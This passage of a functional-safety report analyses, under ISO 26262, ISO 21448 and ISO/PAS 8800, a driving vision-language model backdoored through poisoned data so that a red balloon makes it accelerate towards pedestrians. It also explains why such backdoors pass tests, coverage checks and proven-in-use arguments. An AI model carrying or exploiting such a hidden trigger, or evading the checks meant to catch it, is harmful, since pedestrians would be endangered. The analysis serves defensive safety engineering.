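The engineer has rated the wrong thing. Exposure concerns situations in which the failure would be dangerous. Here the failure is the acceleration, which is dangerous because a pedestrian is in the car's path, with or without a balloon. The balloon helps explain why the failure happens, so it belongs in the search for causes. The ASIL has no factor for how often a failure occurs, because it determines how much work engineers must put into preventing the failure. If they lowered it because the failure was rare, they would be assuming the result that the work is meant to achieve.

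Bagschik and colleagues warn of the same effect in ordinary analyses, where adding detail to a scene makes it less probable and so lowers the exposure and the ASIL. They therefore described their scenes very coarsely. For example, the weather was either valid or invalid, and the hard shoulder held either nothing, a solid object or a vulnerable one. A pedestrian with a balloon would have counted as a vulnerable object.

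The mistake is harmless if the analysis also contains a row for an ordinary pedestrian. Lindland explains that a function takes the highest ASIL from any of its situations, so a function rated QM in 90 situations and ASIL A in one is ASIL A. A row at ASIL D for pedestrians in general would likewise override the balloon row. The mistake becomes dangerous when engineers give the balloon its own safety goal, such as "the car must not accelerate towards balloons", and develop the protection against it to ASIL A.

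### When the pedestrian brings the trigger

The rule that exposure describes the situation and leaves out the cause works well for ordinary faults because they occur independently of the situation. A corroded connector fails at the same rate whether or not somebody is crossing the road. The rate of hazardous events is then the failure rate multiplied by the share of time a pedestrian is ahead. If a fault made the car accelerate once in 10 million hours, and a pedestrian was ahead 5% of the time, the car would accelerate towards a pedestrian once in 200 million hours.

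That multiplication is wrong for the balloon because the pedestrian carries the object that sets off the failure, so nearly every failure occurs with a pedestrian ahead. At the same failure rate, the car would accelerate towards a pedestrian once in 10 million hours, twenty times as often as the multiplication gives. The relevant probability is that of the situation given the failure, and an attacker who chooses a trigger that people carry makes it close to one.

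If this coincidence changes the exposure rating at all, it should raise it. An engineer who used the duration method and got E3 should move to E4, since a pedestrian is present in far more than 10% of the failures. That raises the driverless car's rating from ASIL C to ASIL D. The engineer who chose E1 noticed that balloons are rare but overlooked that a person accompanies each one.

ISO 26262 covers dependent failures, which Ansys defines as failures whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. But the term applies to failures of technical elements, such as two sensors that share a power supply. A pedestrian is not an element of the item, so an engineer who looked only for dependent failures might not notice the link between the failure and the situation.

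A rare trigger object justifies an E1 rating only if the engineer knows the trigger and nobody is trying to cause harm. Neither is a safe assumption here. In the tests by Ni and colleagues, a traffic cone worked almost as well on LLaVA-1.5 as the balloon did, and cones are common. An attacker can also make a rare object common for an afternoon, for example by handing out balloons at a street festival.

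Fleet size also matters because every car with the same altered model has the same backdoor, whereas a worn part fails in one car at a time. If each of 100,000 cars met a pedestrian with a red balloon once in two years, the fleet would have 50,000 such encounters a year. Lindland notes that the exposure rating does not depend on the number of vehicles, so engineers cannot account for fleet size there. They don't have to consider it elsewhere in the analysis either, since Koopman and Widen find no explicit requirement in ISO 26262 to quantify the net risk of the whole system.

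### Why safeguards earn no credit yet

The car may well have an emergency brake that would stop it before it reached the pedestrian, but engineers have to ignore any such mechanism inside the item during the hazard analysis. Bagschik and colleagues quote the 2011 edition's rule that safety mechanisms planned for the item or present in earlier versions of it "shall not be considered".

Without this rule, the reasoning would be circular. If engineers took credit for the emergency brake and rated the acceleration as controllable in general (C0), the event would need no ASIL, and they would have no safety requirement to make the brake reliable. Engineers therefore rate the acceleration as if the emergency brake did not exist, arrive at ASIL D, and use that level to decide how dependable the brake has to be.

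The standard allows engineers to take account of safeguards outside the item, called external measures, if they are available and sufficiently independent. The result can therefore depend on how the item is defined. If the item is only the automated driving function, a separate radar-based brake from another supplier might count in its favour. If the item is the whole vehicle, as Koopman and Widen prefer, the same brake is inside it and does not count. A brake that relied on the VLM to recognise pedestrians should not count in either case, because the trigger object could disable it together with the planner.

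Because Level 4 and Level 5 cars have no driver to rely on, Shinde and colleagues propose assessing transferability, the system's ability to hand control to a fallback that brings the car to a safe condition in time. They divide it into four classes, from T0 for a seamless transfer to T3 for no achievable fallback, and want engineers to support each class with measured success rates and their statistical uncertainty. They also compare the class the system was designed to achieve with the class that tests support in particular conditions, because a fallback that pulls over to the hard shoulder is useless if the shoulder is blocked.

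The proposal would make claims about fallbacks easier to check. But Shinde and colleagues also want transferability to count as part of controllability when engineers determine the ASIL. If the fallback is inside the item, lowering the rating because of good transferability would give credit for an internal safety mechanism, which the standard forbids. Engineers can avoid this conflict by keeping the driverless car's controllability at C3 and using the transferability measurements afterwards as evidence that the fallback meets the ASIL D requirements. The fallback would still have to start, and a backdoored model that confidently calls for acceleration may report no error, so another part of the car has to detect that something is wrong.

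### Writing the safety goal

Every hazardous event with an ASIL needs a safety goal, which *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) describes as a top-level requirement from which engineers derive all the later safety requirements. Stolte and colleagues wrote each of theirs in one line, such as "Unintended acceleration must be prevented." That wording leaves a gap for a car driven by a VLM, because if "intended" means whatever the model commands, a car that accelerates on a backdoored model's command still meets the goal.

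A more useful goal refers to something that engineers can measure without consulting the model. With figures chosen for this example, the goal for the driverless car could read:

> While a person is in the car's path and less than 30 metres ahead, the automated driving function shall not accelerate the car by more than 0.5 metres per second squared for longer than 0.2 seconds (ASIL D). In the safe state, the car is stationary in its lane, with no drive torque and the brakes on, until someone confirms that its surroundings are clear.

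A test engineer can check this goal with an accelerometer and a dummy. The goal applies whatever made the car accelerate, so the balloon attack would violate it. To meet the goal, the car must detect a person ahead using a source of information that the trigger cannot corrupt. The VLM's own description of the scene is not such a source, because the poster that Fernandez and colleagues tested often removed the pedestrian from that description.

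*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) defines the safe state as an operating mode without an unreasonable level of risk. It must suit the car. For the cruise control described above, the safe state was "disengaged", because a driver was there to take over. A driverless car that only disengaged would roll on towards the pedestrian. Stopping may not be enough either. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over, dragging the pedestrian underneath. The safe state above therefore keeps the car stationary until someone has checked around it.

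Engineers must also set a deadline for reaching the safe state. ISO 26262 uses the fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly how long a fault can last before a hazardous event may follow. In the running example, the car must be braking fully within 1.1 seconds of the start of the acceleration, including the time needed to detect the problem, switch to the fallback and build up brake pressure. The deadline is shorter for a pedestrian closer than 20 metres.

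The supervised car could have the same safety goal at ASIL C, or at ASIL D if the engineers do not trust the driver to react. In its safe state, the system could be disengaged, with the driver warned and in control. If the system cut engine power as soon as the acceleration began, the car would continue at about 30 km/h, and the driver would have 1.9 seconds to get the brakes working instead of 1.1.

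Stolte and colleagues used a similar effect when they divided one of their goals. The goal that the vehicle must not cross the edge of the hard shoulder was originally rated ASIL D, which applied to the sensors, control logic and steering. They added a separate goal that limited the steering angle, so the vehicle could drift into traffic only slowly and other drivers had more time to respond. The new goal was rated ASIL D, and the original goal fell to ASIL B.

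Limiting acceleration would help the pedestrian much less. If the car could never accelerate at more than 1 metre per second squared, a supervising driver would have about 1.5 seconds to get the brakes working. Without a driver, the car would still hit the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. Even with no acceleration, it would hit them at 30 km/h, because the model's wrong answer has also replaced the command to brake. The first row of the guide-word table, in which the car does not brake, therefore needs its own safety goal. This goal could require the driverless car to detect a person in its path and stop before reaching them. With the same ratings of S3, E4 and C3, it would also have ASIL D.

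## Whether planted behaviour counts as a fault under ISO 26262

Once engineers have a safety goal that forbids acceleration towards a person, they look for the faults that could violate it. If a backdoor in the VLM counts as one of those faults, they have to prevent or control it with the rigour that the goal's ASIL requires. If it doesn't, they can complete the ISO 26262 analysis without considering it.

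### Random hardware faults and systematic faults

ISO 26262 covers random hardware failures and systematic failures. In a random hardware failure, a solder joint might crack or radiation might flip a bit in memory. Nobody can predict which car will fail next, but engineers can estimate the failure rate and compare it with a target.

A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, implementation or development process. eInfochips' *Automotive Functional Safety ISO26262 FAULTS and FAILURES* describes a systematic fault as one whose failure appears deterministically, so every car with the same mistake fails under the same conditions. Engineers can't look up a rate for such mistakes, so they rely on careful development, with stricter methods for a higher ASIL.

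A backdoor is not a random hardware fault. The memory holds the weights (the model's learned numbers) exactly as the supplier delivered them, and the processor multiplies them correctly. Some safety computers run the same program on two processors and compare the results at every step. With a backdoored model, both processors would compute "accelerate", so the results would match. A checksum would only confirm that the weights had not changed since delivery.

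### Is a backdoor a systematic fault?

ISO 26262 defines malfunctioning behaviour relative to the design intent of the item, which here is the carmaker's driving function. The carmaker did not intend its cars to accelerate at pedestrians, whatever the supplier wanted. The altered weights therefore make the item depart from its design intent in every car that has them.

The planted behaviour is systematic even though the balloon did not trigger it on every image in the tests by Ni and colleagues. The balloon tended to fail in cluttered scenes, much as a systematic programming error may appear only at certain speeds.

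The attacker's purpose is also hard to use in deciding whether planted behaviour is a fault. Suppose an employee of the supplier accidentally mislabels several thousand training images, and the model learns to accelerate when a red balloon appears. Engineers would call that a systematic fault. An attacker who mislabelled the same images on purpose would produce the same weights, so it would be odd to call them faulty only when the mislabelling was accidental.

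Planted behaviour could count as a fault even though it is in the model's weights and the program runs exactly as written. The weights resemble calibration data, which ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) defines as parameter values that engineers apply after building the software, such as the limit stop for a throttle valve. A wrong throttle limit can make correct code dangerous, and it is surely a fault. Planted behaviour is harder to deal with because an engineer can check a throttle limit against its permitted range, but no individual weight among billions has a correct value.

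The safety goal forbids acceleration towards any person, so a car that accelerates towards someone because of a red balloon violates it, even though no requirement mentions balloons. The lack of such a requirement is a stronger objection to calling the model itself faulty. If the carmaker requires the right answer on 99% of test images, a model can meet that requirement and still give the wrong answer on every image with a red balloon, as long as those images make up no more than 1% of the test set.

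A more serious difficulty is that the standard's remedies are designed for mistakes. Reviews and tests work well when people trying to build a safe product make errors, but a saboteur can choose a behaviour that these checks are likely to miss. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* treats functional safety as only one aspect of an automated vehicle's safety and lists security against malicious attacks separately.

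ISO faced a similar question when it wrote ISO 21448. In the introduction, ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be considered systematic faults, but it treats them separately because they need different measures and because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with deviations from it.

The point about different measures supports leaving sabotage to the cybersecurity engineers, but the point about deviations supports calling the backdoor a fault, because a backdoored model deviates from the intended functionality. Based on the wording, a backdoor seems to be a systematic fault, and it fits that term better than a functional insufficiency does.

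The poster that misleads an unaltered model is different because the model has the weights the carmaker meant to install, and the weakness is a limit in what it can do. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 2* (2018) excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems from its scope, meaning how well they work when nothing is wrong with them. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, likewise write that ISO 26262 was not designed for the performance limits of AI components. The poster therefore fits better in an ISO 21448 analysis, even though the acceleration it causes would violate the same safety goal.

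### What the standard's measures would reveal in a supplied model

Calling the backdoor a systematic fault obliges engineers to deal with it but doesn't help them find it. They look for faults mainly by testing against requirements. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) explains that Part 6 of ISO 26262 arranges software development in a V. Engineers refine the safety requirements into a software design on the way down, then test the software against those requirements on the way up. They might test the VLM with pedestrians at different distances, at night and in rain. They would have no particular reason to include a pedestrian holding a red balloon, so the altered model could pass every test.

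In ordinary software, a second check, branch coverage, would probably expose the planted behaviour. ISO defines branch coverage as the percentage of branches in a program's control flow that the tests execute. If a saboteur had written "if there is a red balloon, accelerate" into the code, tests without a balloon would never execute that branch, and the coverage report would show the gap. A neural network has no such branch and performs largely the same calculations on every image, so a few ordinary photographs can cover all the code without revealing the backdoor.

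The carmaker can also use its contract with the supplier. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2018) covers criteria for selecting suppliers and includes an example of a development interface agreement, which divides the safety work between customer and supplier. Fraunhofer's German slides on distributed development, *Verteilte Entwicklung nach ISO 26262*, present this agreement as the tool for starting and planning the joint work.

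Such an agreement could help if the supplier is honest and someone else has poisoned its training data, as in the attack by Shuai and colleagues. The carmaker could require access to the data and weights, and a record of where each batch of data came from. It could then inspect the data or train the model further on its own clean images. Further training on clean images largely removed the football backdoor in the experiment by Ni and colleagues. If the supplier is the attacker, however, the carmaker can't rely on the records the supplier provides.

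A VLM for driving may start as a general-purpose model, so the rules for reusing existing software matter too. Under Part 2, engineers who reuse an element must analyse whether it can meet its safety requirements in its new operational context. The standard tests for a model like LLaVA-1.5 involve answering questions about pictures, so engineers should conclude that good results on them are weak evidence about braking for pedestrians. This analysis would justify further testing but would not reveal the planted behaviour.

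Part 8 also has procedures for qualifying software components and for arguing from field data that a product is "proven in use". Suppose 100,000 cars with the altered model each drive 400 hours a year. After a year without an accident, the carmaker has 40 million hours of seemingly strong evidence, but it covers only the conditions those cars met. An attacker can choose a trigger object that almost never appears by chance and wait to use it until the model has a good record.

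The proven-in-use argument also requires the new product to be identical to the earlier one, or very similar in its definition and conditions of use. A supplier that had trained the model further would have to justify the similarity. Benchmark scores would be a poor justification, because they hardly changed when Ni and colleagues planted their backdoors.

The last of these measures is to evaluate the tools used in development. Engineers ask whether an error in a tool, such as a compiler, could introduce a fault into the product or cause them to miss one. Training software is one of these tools, and an evaluation might find a version that corrupted the weights. With poisoned data, however, the training software works properly, and the model learns the planted behaviour from the altered images.

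### An independent limiter on acceleration

Engineers can protect the pedestrian without finding the backdoor if they place a limiter between the planner and the motor and brake controllers. The limiter checks every acceleration request against its own measurement of the road ahead, and blocks the request if someone is in the car's path and too close. It does not use the VLM's explanation or confidence, so it treats a planted command, a programming error and an accidental misreading of the scene in the same way.

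The limiter may not have to recognise people. It can block acceleration whenever radar or lidar detects something solid in the car's path. Engineers can then keep its rules short enough to specify, review and test with the conventional methods of ISO 26262, which is hardly possible for a model with billions of weights.

In the driverless car, the limiter must also brake, because blocking the acceleration alone would leave the car travelling towards the pedestrian at 30 km/h. If it takes half a second to detect the person, overrule the planner and build up brake pressure, the car covers about 4.5 metres in that time and reaches 35 km/h. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it then stops within another 6 metres, more than 9 metres from the pedestrian. In the supervised car, the limiter could cut engine power and leave the braking to the driver.

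The limiter can block acceleration on weak evidence, but it should require stronger evidence to brake. If the radar mistakes a metal sign for an obstacle, blocking acceleration delays the car by a few seconds, whereas braking hard could cause the car behind to hit it.

Every torque request has to pass through the limiter, which gives no protection if the planner can send requests directly to the motor controller. Engineers should also check how an existing emergency brake responds to the accelerator, since some of these systems disengage when the driver presses the pedal hard. An automated request for strong acceleration should not disengage them.

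A limiter protects only people its sensors detect, so its own performance needs an ISO 21448 analysis. It also restricts only acceleration, and Ni and colleagues planted sudden braking as well as sudden acceleration. It would not help a car whose model braked hard for no reason on a fast road.

### Dividing ASIL D between the model and the limiter

The safety goal for the driverless car has ASIL D. Part 2 confirms that controllability can include a pedestrian's ability to avoid the harm, but this does not change the rating here. Few engineers would try to develop a whole VLM to ASIL D. The standard also allows ASIL decomposition, defined as dividing redundant safety requirements between sufficiently independent elements that serve the same safety goal. Each element can then have a lower ASIL than the goal.

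Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets engineers divide an ASIL D requirement into two at ASIL B, into one at C and one at A, or into one at D and one at QM. An equal division relies on two moderately reliable safeguards being unlikely to fail together. If the model and the limiter both have ASIL B, each must be able, by itself, to prevent the car from accelerating towards people.

A backdoor undermines this division. When the balloon appears, the model's safeguard fails as the attacker intended, and the pedestrian is protected only by the limiter, which is rated ASIL B in a situation that called for ASIL D. Dividing the requirement into ASIL C and ASIL A is worse if the limiter gets ASIL A. The division that remains adequate under attack assigns ASIL D to the limiter and QM to the model, because the safety argument then does not depend on the model.

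The model's quality still matters. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm warn against treating QM components as harmless. Their example is a Level 2 system that lets the driver go hands-free when its perception software judges the road suitable. Their ISO 26262 analysis rated wrongful activation of this function only QM because the driver remained responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis of the same event found a hazard with severity S2 and controllability C2, which they traced to a possible flaw in what the perception software had learned. They responded by requiring diverse sensing. A driving model rated QM would likewise still need the ISO 21448 work.

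Decomposition also leaves some obligations at their original level. It does not apply to the requirements on random hardware failures, and ISO 26262 keeps confirmation measures (the reviews, audits and assessments of the safety work) at the level of the safety goal. In the driverless car, these measures would remain at ASIL D even if the engineers assigned ASIL B to both elements.

A carmaker might prefer to treat a separately supplied limiter as an external measure and use it to lower the rating in the hazard analysis. Under Part 2, its engineers could not then count the limiter again in the functional safety concept, the plan for meeting the safety goals.

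### What independence demands

Decomposition is valid only if no single problem can disable both safeguards. ISO distinguishes a cascading failure, in which one element's failure makes another fail, from a common cause failure, in which one event or root cause makes several elements fail directly. The cause can lie outside all of the elements, so a balloon or a poster could be a common cause.

Two elements can agree even when both are wrong. In one of ISO's examples, a system compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If something affects both sensors in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the system accepts two wrong readings. Two perception networks trained on the same poisoned data could likewise agree, wrongly, that the road is clear.

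A limiter that relied on the VLM's own list of objects would be open to a cascading failure. If the trigger object made the VLM omit the pedestrian from that list, the limiter would allow the car to accelerate because the road would appear empty.

A similar problem can arise when the two elements seem separate. Developers often save computing power by having several functions share one perception network, with a small network added for each task. A backdoor in the shared network can corrupt both the model's decision and the limiter's detection of people.

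A shared camera is less damaging in the balloon case if the limiter has its own clean network, which has not learned to treat the balloon as a signal and so should still detect the pedestrian. But glare or dirt on the lens would blind both elements, and an adversarial poster designed for one network sometimes misleads another. Shared cameras therefore make it hard to claim sufficient independence. A radar or lidar avoids these problems because a balloon's colour or a printed pattern has little effect on its measurements.

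Engineers also need to look for links outside the car, because two models from different suppliers may both be fine-tuned versions of the same public model and so may contain the same backdoor. The limiter and the model can also share a power supply, a processor or an update channel. An attacker who can replace the limiter's software through a shared update channel can disable both safeguards at once, however different their sensors are. Analyses of dependent failures usually consider accidental failures rather than attackers who search for these links, so safety engineers need help from people who study attackers.

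### What safety and cybersecurity teams have to exchange

The 2011 edition of ISO 26262 predates most of the concern about attacks on cars, and ISO lists references to cybersecurity among the main changes in the 2018 edition. According to the training company Tonex, Part 2 now requires an organisation to create and maintain "effective communication channels" between functional safety, cybersecurity and other relevant teams. This fits Part 2's stated aim of a safety culture that promotes effective communication with related disciplines. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) calls the addition limited because it covers only the interface from functional safety to cybersecurity.

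Part 2 also has a two-page annex of guidance on how the two disciplines might interact. The annex is informative, and ISO states that informative content is not a requirement. A company therefore has to maintain the channel but has much more freedom over what its teams discuss.

For the balloon case, the safety team should tell the cybersecurity team that acceleration towards a pedestrian is rated ASIL D, that the driverless car must be braking within 1.1 seconds, and that the protection depends on the limiter's radar and software. The cybersecurity team should report that a supplier or a poisoned dataset could make the model fail on command. Then the safety engineers would know not to rely on an equal division of ASIL D, and the cybersecurity engineers would know to protect the limiter's update channel. The teams could probably satisfy the requirement by meeting regularly and exchanging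 documents, without anyone raising either point.

### How ISO/PAS 8800 adapts the standards to AI

In December 2024, ISO published separate guidance on AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. A PAS (publicly available specification) is a document that ISO can publish more quickly than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors in AI elements, and ISO gives the trained model as an example of such an element.

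The specification adapts or extends clauses of ISO 26262 for AI systems that malfunction. In an August 2024 draft, ISO named Parts 4 (system development), 6 (software development) and 8 (supporting processes). The specification also extends ISO 21448 for functional insufficiencies and adds a model of how they arise in AI systems. Engineers still need to consider whether the backdoor is a malfunction or a functional insufficiency, but either answer leads to requirements for the VLM.

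Engineers do hazard analysis and risk assessment under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, or under a more specific document such as ISO/TS 5083 on automated driving. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover that work. In the running example, the ASIL D safety goal would therefore come from the ISO 26262 analysis. Engineers would then use ISO/PAS 8800 to derive requirements for the model, such as how reliably it must detect a person at 20 metres, and to plan its data, architecture, testing and monitoring on the road.

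The guidance applies both when AI performs the driving function and when it serves as a safety mechanism. It would therefore cover a limiter that used a neural network to recognise pedestrians, and the engineers would have to provide separate evidence for that network.

ISO considers it impossible to set detailed requirements that would make every AI system acceptably safe, because the applications vary so much and the technology changes quickly. It asks engineers to build an assurance argument for each project, a structured case that links safety claims to evidence. An engineer might claim that the VLM does not accelerate towards people and cite tests on 100,000 images. A good reviewer would ask how the engineer knew that nobody had tampered with the training data, and the protection this approach gives against a backdoor depends heavily on someone asking that question.

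Several parts of ISO/PAS 8800 could help answer that question. The standard includes a safety analysis of datasets, methods for verifying them, and a clause on confidence in AI development frameworks and tools. An analyst who searched the training data might notice an unusual number of balloon images paired with the instruction to accelerate. Its annexes cover redundant architectures, robust learning and saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. A saliency map might show that the model responded to the balloon instead of the person, but only if the test image contained a balloon.

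However, poisoned data and adversarial input do not appear in the specification's scope, introduction or headings, and ISO describes the specification's safety analysis as focused on insufficiencies. An engineer who already has an attack in mind can address it in the dataset analysis or the work on robust learning. The dataset analysis also requires the data, which a carmaker that buys only the finished weights does not have unless the supplier provides it. A dishonest supplier could provide a clean dataset that it did not use to train the model.

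## What the SOTIF analysis of triggering conditions asks about the object

Under ISO 26262, engineers can reach the right safety goal without mentioning the balloon that acts as the trigger. Under ISO 21448 (SOTIF), they come closer to considering it, because they must search for and record conditions on the road that make a car dangerous even when nothing in it is broken. The balloon fits the standard's definition of such a condition, but an engineer would still have to think of it.

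### From the balloon to the collision

ISO describes the danger as a chain of causes, and the table shows where the running example fits in that chain. The scenario is a sequence of scenes that may last only a few seconds. The output insufficiency is the wrong output of a single element.

| Link in the chain | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Scenario | A car drives along a town street at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 20 metres ahead |
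| Triggering condition | The pedestrian is holding a red balloon in plain view of the camera |
| Functional insufficiency | The model has learned to call for acceleration when it sees the balloon |
| Output insufficiency | The model outputs "accelerate" |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared |
| Hazardous event | It does so with the pedestrian in its path |
| Harm | It hits the pedestrian at nearly 50 km/h, unless a driver or another system brakes in time |

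ISO defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario" that "serves as an initiator" for a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. If intent is left aside, a balloon in a pedestrian's hand meets every part of this definition. It is a specific condition of a scenario, and it initiates the reaction, since the altered model rarely called for acceleration without it. The reaction contributes to hazardous behaviour because the car speeds up towards a person. The definition has no criterion for why the condition arose.

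The full triggering condition may include more than the balloon. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) describes a case in which a detector misses an object, and the triggering condition includes both the object and whatever made it hard to see, such as bad weather. The balloon tended to fail as a trigger in cluttered scenes, so an exact description of the condition would specify a balloon in an uncluttered view.

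The next link fits less well if the engineer treats the learned response as a performance insufficiency, ISO's term for a technical limit. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes two typical weaknesses of machine learning: a model may react unpredictably to new events, or inconsistently to similar inputs. The backdoored model does neither. It learned its response from edited pictures and also gave it on real photographs, so it generalised well from bad examples. The review also mentions biased training data, which is a closer match.

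An engineer could instead blame the specification, because ISO also counts gaps in the requirements derived for individual elements as insufficiencies of specification. If a carmaker never required the model to ignore irrelevant objects, its specification has such a gap.

If the engineer knows that someone altered the weights, "systematic fault" under ISO 26262 is still the better term. But an engineer who has only seen the car speed up near balloons doesn't know the cause. The model could have learned the same response by chance from data nobody had tampered with, for example if balloons appeared mostly outside car showrooms where the recorded cars were pulling away. That would be a performance insufficiency, so it makes sense to keep the behaviour in the SOTIF analysis until someone has established its cause.

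Harm in the supervised car may involve a second insufficiency. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm requires one triggering condition that produces the wrong trajectory, an inattentive driver, and another condition that stops the camera from detecting the inattention. In the running example, these could be the balloon, a driver looking at a phone, and low sun shining into the monitoring camera.

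### Specifying the function

Under Clause 5 of ISO 21448, engineers specify what the function should do and where it may operate. Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, give an example for a trajectory planner on German motorways. The planner's operational design domain includes temperatures from −20 to 50 °C, winds below force 8 and speeds up to 130 km/h, and excludes pedestrians and bicycles.

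A specification for the car in town would have to include pedestrians but would be unlikely to list what they may carry, so a person with a balloon falls within the operating conditions by default. The specification also needs a driving policy, which ISO defines as the rules for acceptable actions at the vehicle level. One rule could be that the car does not accelerate while a person is in its path. Under that rule, engineers can recognise the acceleration as wrong without knowing how a balloon affects the model.

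ISO 21448 also allows a supplier to develop a component out of context, as Conrad and Schildbach do with their planner. The supplier documents its assumptions about use, the triggering conditions it has found, and the insufficiencies those conditions activate. If the model had a backdoor, a dishonest supplier would leave the balloon off the list of triggering conditions, and an honest supplier with poisoned training data would not know to include it.

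### Deciding how much risk to accept

Clause 6 covers hazards and the risk they pose. Engineers can apply guide words to the intended behaviour, much as they do under ISO 26262. Czarnecki and Kuwajima list unintended acceleration among the hazardous behaviours of a speed-control function. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025), engineers can drop a behaviour if each of its hazards is controllable in general or harmless. Acceleration towards a pedestrian is neither, so it stays in the analysis.

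Czarnecki and Kuwajima sort the conditions of a scenario by whether they affect the harm and whether they affect what the sensors receive. A person in the car's path affects both, while road friction affects only the harm. The colour of an obstacle affects only the camera image, and a balloon belongs in the same category. Their method leaves conditions of this last kind out of the severity assessment in Clause 6 and considers them in Clause 7, when engineers look for causes.

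Engineers set an acceptance criterion instead of assigning an ASIL. The criterion defines how much risk may remain. Betschinske and colleagues list several principles that ISO allows for setting it. For example, engineers can require that the risk be as low as reasonably practicable or that the system prevent more harm than it causes.

ISO's worked example is an emergency brake that sometimes activates for no reason. It must not do so more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers calculate this benchmark by dividing the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of such collisions, and they can apply a safety factor to make it stricter.

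The same method could give a criterion for acceleration towards pedestrians. Suppose the cars in a country drive 600 billion kilometres a year and hit 30,000 pedestrians. The benchmark is then one collision per 20 million kilometres. If a car has a person in its path once every 100 kilometres, it must not accelerate towards them more than once in 200,000 such encounters. This cautiously assumes that every wrong acceleration causes a collision. ISO's example makes a similar assumption about unintended braking.

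### Judging the car's response to the balloon

Under Clause 7, engineers look for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions and judge how the system responds to them. The clause has separate subclauses for planning algorithms and for sensors and actuators.

The balloon need not impair sensing. The model can output an instruction to accelerate even when the camera delivers a sharp image and the radar detects the pedestrian. An engineer who checked only whether the car had detected everyone would find nothing wrong. The poster that Fernandez and colleagues tested also affected sensing, because the models often stopped mentioning the pedestrian.

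For planning, Conrad and Schildbach report that ISO suggests looking at, among other things, road infrastructure, other road users' behaviour, known limitations of the algorithm and "known insufficiencies of the specification of machine learning". The last category could cover the balloon, but only after someone has found the problem. Perception and planning are also harder to separate in a VLM that turns an image directly into a manoeuvre, because there is no intermediate object list to show whether the mistake arose in seeing or in deciding.

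A single wrong answer may be harmless. Czarnecki and Kuwajima analyse a car that approaches a stationary vehicle at 54 km/h and should start braking gently 117.5 metres away. That car can still avoid a collision if the interruptions in its braking total less than about two seconds. The car in the running example can lose only 1.1 seconds. If its model produces an answer every half second, and full braking begins with the first correct one, the car can recover from two wrong answers in a row but not three.

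To compare the response with the acceptance criterion, engineers also need to know how often the condition arises. Suppose a car drives 10,000 kilometres a year and encounters someone with a red balloon once every two years, and that the person is in the car's path in one of every hundred encounters. The car would meet someone with a red balloon in its path once every 2 million kilometres. If it accelerates in nine out of ten of these encounters, it does so about nine times as often as the criterion allows.

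A trigger object ten times rarer would meet the same criterion, although the car would still accelerate towards almost everyone who carried it. An average per kilometre is therefore a poor reason to accept a condition that engineers know about. They should judge the car's response to the balloon itself, and that response is clearly unacceptable.

### A completed row for the balloon

*Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues, 2023) includes part of an analysis sheet for a driverless robot platform that uses four lidars to brake for obstacles. The table shows the sheet's entry for heavy snow next to an entry for the driverless car in the running example.

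| Field | Heavy snow | Red balloon |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition | Visibility below 0.5 km and more than 5 mm of precipitation an hour | A person in the car's path, 20 metres ahead, holds a red balloon in plain view |
| Cause | The lidar may no longer see as far as the obstacle | The model has learned to call for acceleration when it sees the balloon |
| Consequence for the vehicle | It cannot stop before the obstacle | It accelerates and hits the person at nearly 50 km/h |
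| Severity | S2 | S3 |
| Exposure | E1 | E4 for a person ahead; estimate the balloon's frequency separately |
| Controllability | C3 | C3 |
| Intended reaction | Detect the obstacle and brake | Detect the person and brake |
| Does the behaviour deviate? | Yes | Yes |
| Measure | Add radar | Add an independent limiter; retrain the model on clean images |

At 20 metres, the supervised car would get the same ratings.

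In the exposure field, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues seem to rate how often heavy snow occurs. That is reasonable in a SOTIF analysis because Clause 7 requires an estimate of how likely each condition is to lead to a hazard. The rarity of balloons can therefore count here, though using it to lower the ASIL would have been a mistake. Keeping this frequency separate from the exposure used for the ASIL makes it harder to copy an E1 for balloons into the ISO 26262 analysis.

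### Changing the function

If the response is unacceptable, Clause 8 calls for changes. ISO's categories of measures include system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. Handing control to the driver would not help at 20 metres, because little of the 1.1 seconds would remain after the system's warning. A functional restriction is also impractical, because a carmaker could not keep a car that drives in towns away from balloons. That leaves system modification, such as the limiter or further training.

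Further training on balloon images might remove this response but not another one triggered by a traffic cone. The limiter covers both because it reacts to the person in the road. Where possible, the measure in a SOTIF row should therefore address all wrong accelerations, even if the row names a single object.

Engineers then update the specification and repeat the analysis, because a change can introduce a new weakness. Conrad and Schildbach found that their planner and the controller that follows its trajectory could make the car oscillate. To prevent this, they kept the first four steps of each planned trajectory fixed, which added 200 milliseconds to the reaction time, a delay they considered acceptable on a motorway. At 30 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time, so engineers would have to reassess the delay before using the planner near pedestrians.

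### How analysts find candidate conditions

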